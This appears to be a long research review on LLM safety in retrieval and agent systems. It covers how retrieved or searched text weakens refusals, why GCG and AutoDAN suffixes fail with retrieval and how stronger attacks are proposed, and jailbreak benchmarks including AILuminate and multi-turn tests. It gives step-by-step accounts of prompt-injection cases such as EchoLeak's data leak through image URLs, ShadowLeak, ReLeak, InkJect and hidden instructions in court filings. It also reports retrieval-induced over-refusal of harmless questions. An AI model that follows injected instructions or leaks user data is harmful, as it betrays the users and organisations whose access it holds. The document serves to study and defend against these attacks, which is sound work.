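All the evidence supports harmful content as one cause. Llama-3-8B was four times as likely to give an unsafe answer with an unsafe set of passages, and every model in *RAG-Safety-Bench* did worse when the answer was in the documents. But harmful content cannot account for most of the increase that An and colleagues found, unless they overlooked a great many unsafe passages.

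The length of the retrieved text alone explains little. Random documents made the models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* safer. The researchers did not match the lengths, and in one published example the three random articles came to about 8,300 characters, compared with 33,900 for the on-topic ones. But if length were the main cause, the longest inputs would have caused the most harm. In most of the models, the three on-topic articles caused far less harm than the single article with the answer. An and colleagues found that one passage was enough to change a model's behaviour and that more passages made it worse. All those passages were relevant to the questions, so the result does not show whether length or subject mattered.

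In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) provide the strongest support for the third explanation. They gave eight open models a tool for fetching web pages and tested 320 harmful requests, each naming a page to read first. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The mean score was 1.80 with no page, 2.66 with an on-topic page and 1.72 with an off-topic one. The share of responses scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% with on-topic pages.

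Some of the on-topic pages gave useful help with the harmful request, so Nawal and colleagues graded each page by whether it assisted or opposed the request. Pages that directly assisted it raised the mean score to 2.91. Pages that opposed it, such as safety warnings, still raised the score to 2.25. In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat without a retrieved page but wrote one when given a page telling fire wardens how to respond to an emergency. The harmful details in such responses were often absent from the page. When the researchers masked words specific to the subject, the model refused again, as one would expect if the subject had led the model to use its own knowledge.

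The reported 25% increase in harm from opposing pages is easier to interpret as 0.45 points out of a possible four, because the scale starts at 1. The effect was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. Three of the eight also appear in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, and the two studies agree on all three despite using different documents, questions and judges. Opposing pages raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90, while Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable change. Most likely, relevant text can draw out harmful knowledge, but some models' training largely prevents this.

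### Why the studies may disagree

An and colleagues found large increases with safe passages in most of their models, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase in only one of their five. The studies had no model in common. *RAG-Safety-Bench* includes newer models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families that An and colleagues tested, and developers may have improved the safety training of these newer models.

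The studies also used different kinds of questions. *RAG-Safety-Bench* contains questions about facts in particular articles and excludes requests to write harmful content. A model may not have learned such a fact, and then no passage can elicit it. Many of An and colleagues' requests were for speeches, guides or advice, which a model can write from general knowledge. Llama-3-8B became less safe in areas of this kind, such as misinformation and political campaigning. Many of the HarmBench requests in Nawal and colleagues' test are also open-ended.

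The studies also defined "safe" differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser rejected on-topic documents that even partly answered the question. An and colleagues kept passages if their two judges found no harmful answer in them, but some, like the one about GPS trackers, still contained facts a model could misuse. Their retriever, BM25, may have made this more likely. It matches words, so the paragraphs it retrieved may have been closer to the question than the openings of long articles on a related subject. For a question about incendiary devices, one set of on-topic articles in *RAG-Safety-Bench* covered non-lethal weapons, a rocket launcher and a mortar.

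The choice of judges could explain some of the remaining difference. An and colleagues used one classifier, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser required two of three judges to agree. Requiring agreement removes false alarms, but it also misses some real harm that only one judge detects. Running the *RAG-Safety-Bench* models on An and colleagues' questions and passages, with the same judges, would show how much each difference matters.

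### Models that do their own searching

In both of these studies, the model received documents it had not chosen, whereas a *search agent* decides whether to search and what to search for. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl et al., 2025) compared five fairly small models with agents built on them that could search Wikipedia or the web. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, for 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest and 250 harmful tasks from SafeArena.

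| Model | XSTest, no search | XSTest, Wikipedia | XSTest, web | SafeArena, no search | SafeArena, Wikipedia | SafeArena, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96 | 68 | 55 | 90 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98 | 86 | 88 | 82 | 65 | 62 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 | 79 | 78 | 88 | 63 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 95 | 81 | 79 | 86 | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96 | 85 | 89 | 75 | 68 | 57 |

Every agent refused less often than the same model did without search, although searching the web was not consistently worse than searching Wikipedia. Fewer refusals did not always mean much more harm, because an agent that doesn't refuse can still give a cautious answer. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate on XSTest fell by 11 percentage points, but its safety score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.93 to 4.76.

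Yu and colleagues also tested uncensored versions of the four open models, in which the internal direction associated with refusal had been removed. They report that agents built on safety-trained models often behaved less safely than the uncensored models did without search. This happened mainly on questions about social bias. On the two sets of harmful requests in the table, the uncensored version of each model refused least.

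In another test with Llama-3.2-3B, a single retrieved document caused most of the drop in safety. Retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds of searching made safety only slightly worse, and an agent with much more accurate searches was about as unsafe. Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved material matters more than its amount or accuracy. However, they measured search accuracy on a separate set of factual claims and did not test random documents. Their agents searched for material related to harmful requests, so most of what they found was probably on topic. Nawal and colleagues' off-topic pages did not increase harm even though the model still had to fetch and use them, which counts against Yu and colleagues' broader claim.

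Yu and colleagues also suggest that instructions to search and summarise make a model treat a request as a task to complete rather than something to assess for safety. Nawal and colleagues found some support for this by delivering the same pages in three ways. The mean harm score was 2.66 when the model fetched the page after receiving the harmful request, 2.47 when the page was already in the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page on a harmless instruction and then received the harmful request. They argue that a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has acted on it. All three scores were well above 1.80, so this effect adds to that of the page itself.

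Retrievers other than BM25 can also reduce refusals. When Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B a retriever that compares embeddings, its refusals fell from 97% to 68% on XSTest and from 82% to 36% on SafeArena. Refusals fell less in larger models. On SafeArena, Wikipedia search reduced them from 82% to 24% for the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) and from 91% to 70% for the largest (27 billion).

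The effect may be much smaller on the best commercial models. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, pages opposing the request raised the harm scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points, and those of the two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. They don't specify the Claude model's version, but the other commercial models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how much search weakens refusals in today's strongest assistants.

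An agent can also retrieve notes on its own past work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined cases in which such notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some of the notes were harmless in themselves, but they described actions to take, which could lead the agent to put acting ahead of safety in a sensitive situation.

### Restoring refusals

A filter that checks only the retrieved documents has little to detect when they are harmless. In Nawal and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 18.8% of the pages that opposed a harmful request and 39.4% of those that directly assisted one. When it received the request and the page together, it stopped 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. But it was mostly reacting to the request, since it stopped only 35.0% when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction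 to summarise the same page.

Replacing full pages with summaries helped, but the mean harm score was still 0.58 points higher than with no page. Filtering the answers worked better, as one would expect if the model supplies the harmful details itself. With the filter, 5.1% of responses were still harmful when the request came with a page, compared with 3.6% when it did not. The filter also had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%, which would make it a nuisance in ordinary use.

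Yu and colleagues told their agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. The agents usually refused more often, but seldom as often as the same model without search. An and colleagues instead recommend including retrieval tasks in safety training. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested a form of this on search agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters, rewarding them for safe search queries as well as safe and useful answers. This training reduced harmful outputs by more than 90% compared with an agent trained only to be useful, and the agents answered ordinary questions about as well. Rewarding safe queries makes sense because harmful answers in that study tended to follow unsafe searches, but it would help less in a system that always searches with the user's own words.

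Training a model to be wary of retrieved text can also make it too cautious. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text among the retrieved passages can make a model refuse a harmless question, and that how often this happens depends on the model, the subject and the amount of harmful text. Some harmless questions can't be answered without such text. A pharmacist's assistant, for instance, has to read about poisons to answer questions about overdoses. A safety test for a retrieval system therefore needs harmless questions on sensitive subjects as well as harmful ones.

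### Why optimised text jailbreaks failed with retrieval

Retrieval weakened refusals to plain questions, but it also disrupted some jailbreaks. An and colleagues tested suffixes from GCG and from AutoDAN, a related method that produces readable suffixes. For each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3, they chose 50 questions that the model refused both with and without retrieved passages, and ran each method five times per question.

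Jailbreak suffixes found without retrieval usually worked on Llama-3-8B when it ran without retrieval, but most failed when the system added retrieved passages, regardless of how many. AutoDAN's suffixes did slightly better than GCG's, probably because they were readable. The gap between success with and without retrieval was smaller for Mistral, the less safe of the two models.

If *q* is the question, *s* the suffix and *R* the retriever, GCG and AutoDAN had optimised *s* for the input

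*i*′ ⊕ *q* ⊕ *s*

but the system gave the model

*i* ⊕ *R*(*q* ⊕ *s*) ⊕ *q* ⊕ *s*

The suffix appears twice in the second expression, once in the model's prompt, after a different instruction and five passages, and once in the retriever's query. Because BM25 gives more weight to rare words, an odd suffix can bring in passages that have little to do with the question.

An and colleagues then optimised the suffixes with retrieval, using five passages fetched for the original question, *R*(*q*), and keeping them fixed during the search. The success rate was high with those passages but fell in actual use, when the suffix changed the query and the retriever returned *R*(*q* ⊕ *s*) instead. It was still higher than for suffixes optimised without retrieval, and was highest when the system retrieved the same number of passages as in the search.

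These results give an operator little reason to rely on retrieval as a defence. The test covered two older models and 50 questions for each, all chosen because the models refused them when asked plainly. It did not include handwritten jailbreaks such as role-plays, which depend less on an exact sequence of tokens. A developer who tests the model only without its search component could also be misled, because in the finished system some suffixes that had worked would fail, and the model would answer some plain questions it had refused.

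A stronger attack could take the retriever into account. An and colleagues suggest fetching new passages after every step of the search, penalising suffixes that change which passages are retrieved, or optimising one suffix over many sets of passages. Fetching new passages at every step would be slow, and the search might never settle on a suffix, because each change to the suffix could change the passages the next step optimises for.

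## EchoLeak and other injections into deployed assistants

Optimised suffixes often fail once a system adds retrieved passages, because they depend on an exact sequence of tokens. An instruction in ordinary English is more robust, and an attacker can put it in the retrieved text itself. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described this attack, known as indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for*, when assistants were beginning to read web pages and call other software. They argued that it let an outsider affect users remotely and cross security boundaries. They classified such attacks using computer security principles and demonstrated several on applications they had built and on real products such as Microsoft's Bing Chat.

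In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office software. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, allowed a single email to make Copilot send a firm's confidential data to an attacker.

### From an email to a leak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published material. The attacker has no account at the company and cannot query its Copilot, but can email an employee. The message is only text, with no attachment or malware for a spam filter to catch, and it stays in the employee's mailbox.

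Later she asks Copilot an ordinary question, perhaps about a project's progress. Copilot searches the emails and files she has permission to read, and retrieves the attacker's message along with the company's documents. All of this text enters the model as one sequence, and the model treats part of the message as an instruction. It copies confidential details from the other documents into the web address of an image in its answer. Her chat window automatically requests the image from that address, and the request carries the details to the attacker's server.

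Security researchers call such an attack *zero-click* because the victim doesn't have to open a message, follow a link or approve anything. Copilot read the email and the chat window fetched the image automatically. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the attacker's message, just as a planted document has to be relevant enough for the retriever to pick it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks EchoLeak into four parts: an email from an attacker, an assistant with access to the organisation's content, a model that follows instructions in retrieved text, and a way for data to get out. An office assistant that could read neither outside email nor internal files would be of little use, so Microsoft's safeguards focused on the last two parts. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, and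 a filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. A *content security policy*, which lists the sites the chat window may load content from, was supposed to block requests to unknown servers. All three failed. Reddy and Gujral also fault the design for mixing outsiders' messages with internal files. Copilot's answer gave the employee no sign that an outside email had influenced it.

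Copilot reads with the employee's permissions, so the attacker in effect gained her access, and she and her employer were the victims. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker and wants something the model should give to nobody. Here, Copilot disclosed only details that the employee was entitled to see and that it should have given her if she had asked. A guardrail that looks for weapon recipes or hate speech would have found nothing wrong with the answer. The harm depended on who had asked for the data and where it went, which a filter cannot judge from the words alone.

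### Severity, repair and evidence of use

EchoLeak has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, gives two severity scores out of 10, a "critical" 9.3 from Microsoft and a "high" 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both use the same scoring system, CVSS, and both rate the ease of exploitation at 3.9, since the attacker needs no account and no action from the user. They differ on the impact, which Microsoft put at 4.7 and the database at 3.6:

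Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

National Vulnerability Database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

CVSS applies the factor of 1.08 when a flaw in one component does damage outside the part of the system that the component's security controls govern. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak did this and also allowed some tampering with information, while the database recorded only a loss of confidentiality within one system. The disagreement shows that assistants fit awkwardly into a scheme designed for ordinary software, because Copilot's job is to carry information between parts of the system that used to be separate.

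Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft privately in January 2025. Microsoft began fixing it on its own servers in the spring and finished in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public vulnerability record and Aim Security's account appeared on 11 June. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation against customers, and on 14 June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed its exploitation status as "none".

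Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection in a production system. "Real-world" describes the product, since only the researchers who found the attack are known to have carried it out. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak carries some weight because the company runs the service and can search its records. But victims of this kind of theft have little to notice or report, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for an attack that locks people out of their files.

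*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to a Gmail account. This attack can be even harder to detect because the outgoing request comes from the provider's servers instead of the user's browser, so a company monitoring its own computers might see no trace of it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

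### Demonstrations in 2026

Microsoft closed the routes that EchoLeak used, but researchers kept finding others. The security company Varonis found two, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, that each required one click on a malicious link. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that SearchLeak could expose a user's mailbox and stored files, and Security.NL's *Microsoft 365 Copilot-lek maakte via één click diefstal e-mails mogelijk* adds the user's calendar. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a third set of flaws, ReLeak, which was again zero-click, and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* gives its dates.

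| Demonstration on Copilot | Found by | What the user had to do | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Security | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Varonis | Open a link | 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Varonis | Open a link | By 19 August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Cato AI Labs | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

In SearchLeak, the link contained text that Copilot processed as the employee's own request. Treating retrieved documents as untrusted would not have helped, because the instruction did not come from a document.

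ReLeak came from the team that found EchoLeak. The team had moved to Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security. They used AI agents to write and test malicious emails, and published the results on 3 December 2026. They found three independent ways for data to leave: through an image address, a document that Copilot created, and the tool Copilot uses to run code. Microsoft's injection classifier stopped none of them. The last patch came three and a half months after the first report. Cato knew of no affected customers.

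Cato's researchers complained that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so it gains from alarm, but Microsoft's patches confirm that the flaws were real. Part of the complaint also seems fair, because Microsoft could block each way for data to leave once it knew of it, but the model still treated text from strangers as instructions. Every new feature that can send or store something may give data another way out.

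The security company Adversa AI found that Grok could leak a user's data when asked to summarise a malicious web page. According to РБК-Украина's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты*, which relays The Register, the data included the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and all their prompts in the current conversation. Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. The attack still worked on 19 August, and xAI had given no date for a fix.

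Adversa also tried its method on Google's Gemini. It could not steal data the same way because Gemini's tool for running code has no direct access to outside websites. That restriction did not prevent a jailbreak. Adversa got Gemini to produce forbidden instructions for an incendiary weapon, although this worked much less often by August.

An injection can also target the person reading an assistant's answers. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes a December 2025 demonstration on Vincent, a legal research assistant made by vLex. Researchers from PromptArmor hid text in a document, and when a user asked Vincent for quotations from it, a fake vLex login screen appeared over the chat. A password typed there would have gone to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

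The evidence is thinner for "InkJect", an attack that the security vendor DeepKeep described in July 2026. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports the company's account, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an image in a public code repository, and a developer then asks an assistant to build something with reference to that repository. In DeepKeep's example, the developer wanted a simple information page, and the assistant silently added a login system with administrator access for the attacker.

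DeepKeep lists Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 as susceptible. It says success varied between them, but Davison's report gives no success rates, number of attempts or comparison with the same instruction as text. DeepKeep's technology chief says models that refused a text attack followed it in an image. That is plausible, but an example can't show how often it happens. *Render Before Reading* found that models favoured typed instructions over pictured ones when the two conflicted. This would count against DeepKeep's attack if the hidden instruction contradicted the developer's request, but an instruction to add something extra need not contradict it.

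### Attempts in court filings

All of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, but people with something to gain have also tried injections against real institutions. Courts in Brazil and Connecticut caught two such attempts in 2026.

In May, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, found that two lawyers had hidden instructions in a filing, telling the court's AI to treat the filing lightly and not to challenge the attached documents. The court's AI system, Galileu, flagged the passage and blocked it before the model processed it. According to Mondaq, the court fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about 84,000 reais or US$16,000, and referred them to the bar.

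In July, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a dispute over health records, filed a motion in a Connecticut court containing tiny white text on a white background that told any AI model to side with him. According to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, a court worker noticed odd spacing. The attempt could not have worked because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings. The judge read the motion on paper and denied it.

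The judge still imposed a sanction on 6 August, partly because Elliott had repeated the tactic after a warning. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that the judge compared the tactic to contacting a judge behind the other party's back, and held that the attempt was wrong whether or not it worked. Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must bring paper copies to the court. The judge also noted that the opposing lawyers might use AI tools, so the hidden text could have misled them even though the court was immune. Elliott called the tactic an "audit" to find out whether the court used AI.

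The news site 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports that ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked about the hidden text, answered that it had noticed and ignored it. This fits Ye and colleagues' suggestion that models resist injections they recognise, but a single informal trial is weak evidence, and a model's explanation of its own answer may be inaccurate.

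Both attempts were crude and failed. They show that people outside security research now try injection. But they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds, because a court is much more likely to discover clumsy hidden text than an instruction that worked unnoticed.

### Teaching a model whom to obey

Training a model to rank instructions by source makes it less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text, and so does marking that text with tags, but neither defense is reliable.

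The success rates of 0–2% that Ye and colleagues measured for standard injections on all models but one are good for one user and one web page, but less reassuring for a large company. If an injection has an independent 1% chance of working on each of 500 employees, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Identical emails to the same assistant would not be independent attempts, and the assistant would never retrieve many of them. But an attacker can vary the wording, and one success may be enough. The low rates also apply only to familiar attacks.

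Marking adds only a few tokens to the input. David C cites work by Microsoft which found that marking makes injection harder, but gives no figures. Reddy and Gujral argue that a hard separation of trusted and untrusted text in the prompt could have blocked EchoLeak. However, they propose to create it with tags and an instruction that the model can fail to follow. Their own table of defences lists this partitioning as insufficient against the automatic leak, though they ran no experiments to test any of the defences.

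A third approach, screening text for known attacks, worked for the Brazilian court but failed twice for Microsoft. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises customers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

The record for EchoLeak classifies it as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. SQL injection belongs to the same family, so the classification encourages the comparison that David C warns against.

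He prefers to think of the model as a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is acting on. He argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its designers should assume that an attacker will sometimes control it and ask what the attacker could then do. If the answer is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job. He says only that injection may never be fully preventable, and he bases this claim on how current models work.

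One rule he recommends is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, the travel assistant could summarise a hotel's email, but while doing so it could not search the company's files or contact an outside server. EchoLeak would therefore have failed even if the model had followed every instruction in the attacker's message.

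Keeping outside text separate from internal files makes the assistant less useful. An employee may well want it to compare the hotel's offer with the company's travel policy, which requires both. Reddy and Gujral suggest using internal sources by default and adding outside messages only when the user asks for them. They report that Microsoft introduced options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts, though its answers may then leave out relevant information. Asking the user to approve each outgoing request would preserve more functions, but would interrupt her and rely on her to spot a bad one.

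CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to preserve more of the assistant's usefulness. David C cites it as one of the first major works in this area. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against fixed rules before any action.

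Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find the hotel limit in the travel policy and send it to her colleague Anna. The plan is to look up the limit, look up Anna's address and send the message. An instruction hidden in the policy document cannot add a fourth step or change the recipient, because the plan was complete before any model read the document. This resembles a parameterised query, which also fixes the command before the data arrives. But the hidden text could still make the second model report a limit of €400 instead of €150, so the design does little to prevent false answers. It also suits some tasks badly, such as "do what Anna's email says", where the plan depends on text that the planning model is not allowed to read.

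Limits outside the model can also fail. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's content security policy, and one of the ReLeak attacks sent data out of a code tool that, according to Punto Informatico, Microsoft's documentation described as closed to outgoing traffic. But an engineer can test whether such a tool can reach an outside server, and a fix then works regardless of what the next email contains. In Adversa's test, Gemini's restriction worked even though the model had been misled.

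David C also recommends logging what the model reads and does, since attackers usually have to refine an injection and their failed attempts may show up as failed tool calls. This works best for the provider, because an outsider with a Copilot subscription could refine the injection on their own account, and the company that later receives the finished email would see none of the failures.

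## The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark and what a test of all three surfaces needs

A company choosing an assistant needs to compare how well products resist attack before its employees start using one, when it has no logs to search for failed attempts. The MLCommons consortium has tried to supply a common measure. Its AILuminate safety benchmark grades chat models by how often they give unsafe answers to hazardous requests. In October 2025, MLCommons added a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, which runs the same kind of test with jailbreak attacks. The draft covers text and images but not retrieval, and its headline results are harder to interpret than they look.

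### How the benchmark works

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes two separate tests. The text test starts with 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and specialised advice. Each prompt first goes to the model unchanged, and a judge model labels the answer "violating" or "non-violating". A program then applies each of a set of known jailbreak tactics, including role-play, misdirection and translation, to every prompt, and the same judge labels the new answers. The tactics' numbering suggests there are 19, which would make 22,800 attack prompts per model. None of these prompts comes from an optimiser such as GCG.

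The main result is the *Resilience Gap*:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack

The image test uses 400 prompts from the Multimodal Safety Test Suite (MSTS), which combines 200 images with two kinds of short sentence. For example, one prompt pairs a picture of a bleach container with the question "Should I drink this?" Neither the picture nor the sentence is harmful alone. The program then applies two attack tactics to these prompts.

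| | Text | Text with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 39 | 5 |
| Hazard categories | 12 | 5 |
| Safe answers without attack | 79.89% | 83.25% |
| Safe answers under attack | 60.07% | 57.98% |
| Resilience Gap | 19.81 points | 25.27 points |
| Models with a lower grade under attack | 35 | 3 |

All 39 text models gave a smaller share of safe answers under attack. Of the 35 whose grade fell, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two. One of the five image models did better under attack.

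The grades run from Poor to Excellent and mostly depend on how a model compares with a reference model. The thresholds in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply that the reference model gave unsafe answers about 15.4% of the time. A text model earns "Good" if it gives unsafe answers 0.5 to 1.5 times as often, or 7.7% to 23.1% of the time. A buyer could easily assume that "Good" means safer than this. The average text model fell from Good to Fair under attack.

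The benchmark weights all tactics equally, so adding weak ones makes every model look more resilient. The two strongest tactics had a large effect on text models, and the weakest had hardly any. The effects also varied widely between models. One image tactic got an unsafe answer every time from one model and never from another. Goel and colleagues accept that the results depend critically on which tactics they include.

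The Resilience Gap can also be misleading without the two scores it is calculated from. A model that refuses everything has a gap of zero, as does one that answers every harmful request even without an attack. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 text categories, 6.41 points, but it also had the lowest share of safe answers before any attack, at 59.28%. Goel and colleagues publish all three numbers, which helps, but the benchmark does not count refusals of harmless requests.

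A buyer also can't use the results to choose between products, because Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight models, removed the models' names, and skipped any that did not run easily in their system. They describe the release as a test of the method, not a ranking.

### Errors by the judge

The judge for the text test wrongly passed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Goel and colleagues measured these rates on 921 items they had altered with the attack tactics. They chose this judge from five candidates because it best balanced the two kinds of error.

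If a share *t* of a model's answers is truly unsafe, a judge with those error rates will flag a share

*o* = (1 − 0.171)*t* + 0.297(1 − *t*)

The judge flagged 39.9% of the answers given under attack. Solving for *t* gives a true rate of about 19%, less than half the flagged rate. Without an attack, the judge flagged 20.1%. No value of *t* fits that figure, because the formula gives 29.7% even for a perfectly safe model. The judge must therefore have a lower false-alarm rate on answers to plain requests than on the attacked set.

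This affects the Resilience Gap, which is based on the assumption that using one judge for both conditions makes them comparable. If the judge raises more false alarms under attack, some of the 19.81 points come from its mistakes rather than the models' behaviour. The 19% is a rough estimate, because the answers in the 921-item set may differ from those of the 39 models. Comparisons between models in the same test are probably more reliable, since the same judge graded them all under the same attacks. MLCommons warns that the error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions.

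### The text and image gaps are not comparable

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* correctly describes the drop for models with images as "even larger" than the drop for text models. However, the two tests also differ in almost every other respect, so the larger drop does not show that images are the weaker surface.

The text and image tests start from different prompts. Many of the text prompts ask for forbidden information or content, while those in MSTS ask for advice or state an intention, and the judge counts any encouragement as unsafe. The image test covers fewer hazards and uses two tactics, one of which is very effective against some models. With only five models, a single one can also shift the average a lot.

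In the image test, the judge reads a human-written description of the picture, because vision-language models had often failed to understand the MSTS images. Its error rates were much lower there, at 5.5% for missed unsafe answers and 9.0% for false alarms, but Goel and colleagues measured them on the original prompts, not under attack.

A fair comparison would give the same models the same requests in both forms, as Azulay and colleagues did with their ciphers. Averages from two separate tests can't show which form works better on a given model.

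### What version 0.7 changed

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with named results and a more accurate judge. In February it instead published version 0.7, which contains a method for building a benchmark but no new scores. MLCommons (2026) calls version 0.7 "not a Benchmark release". In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as its jailbreak benchmark.

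In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks tend to collect well-known jailbreaks without explaining why they include some and omit others. A model can then score well because its developer has prepared for those attacks. They propose a taxonomy that classifies attacks by how they work, not by intended harm, and puts each prompt in exactly one category. Testers would sample from every main branch and report the results for each separately. They would also check the judge's accuracy on each kind of attack, since the average can hide a failure on, say, encoded answers.

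This would make the selection easier to defend to an auditor, but neither version tests retrieval. Goel and colleagues define a jailbreak as input provided by the user, and mention retrieved text and tool output only as other sources of prompt injection. Maple and colleagues explicitly exclude indirect prompt injection and attacks that take more than one message. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a system would resist an email like the one in EchoLeak.

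MLCommons has other work under way that may fill some of the gaps. It plans more image attacks and tests with video, and *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, also from MLCommons, lists a separate project on the reliability of agents. Separate projects could still miss attacks that cross between surfaces, such as an instruction in a picture that an agent retrieves.

### One message or a conversation

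Most jailbreak benchmarks send one message and score one answer. A real user can change the story after a refusal, break the task into parts or approach the subject gradually. The model's earlier replies become part of its input, so each partial answer may make the next one seem a more natural continuation.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested this on 15 closed models. They did the study for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. They sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each model and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. For nine of the models, the table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

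| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe in the single-turn test, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. With about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, sampling error is about three or four percentage points either way, too little to explain that difference.

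For Amazon's three Nova models, however, success rates were 26 to 35 points lower in conversation. Extra messages can't explain this, because an attacker in a conversation can open with any single-turn attack, so a capable multi-turn attacker should do at least as well on the same request. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different requests or attacks. Conley and Chang organised their single-turn prompts by type of manipulation and their multi-turn attacks by conversational strategy, and they don't describe matching the two request by request. The higher multi-turn rates for other models could therefore also be partly due to the choice of prompts. A better test would take each request that failed as a single message and continue the conversation from there.

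The Grok results are a cleaner comparison because only one setting changed. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn attack success rate by 44.8 points. Readers could learn little from a score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" without knowing whether reasoning was on, and a customer who turned it off to save time or money might not know that this made the model easier to jailbreak.

Attack success depended much more on the model than on the conversational strategy. Averaged over the 15 models, success rates ranged from 20.0% for Crescendo, a method of gradual escalation, to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, success rates varied across models by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

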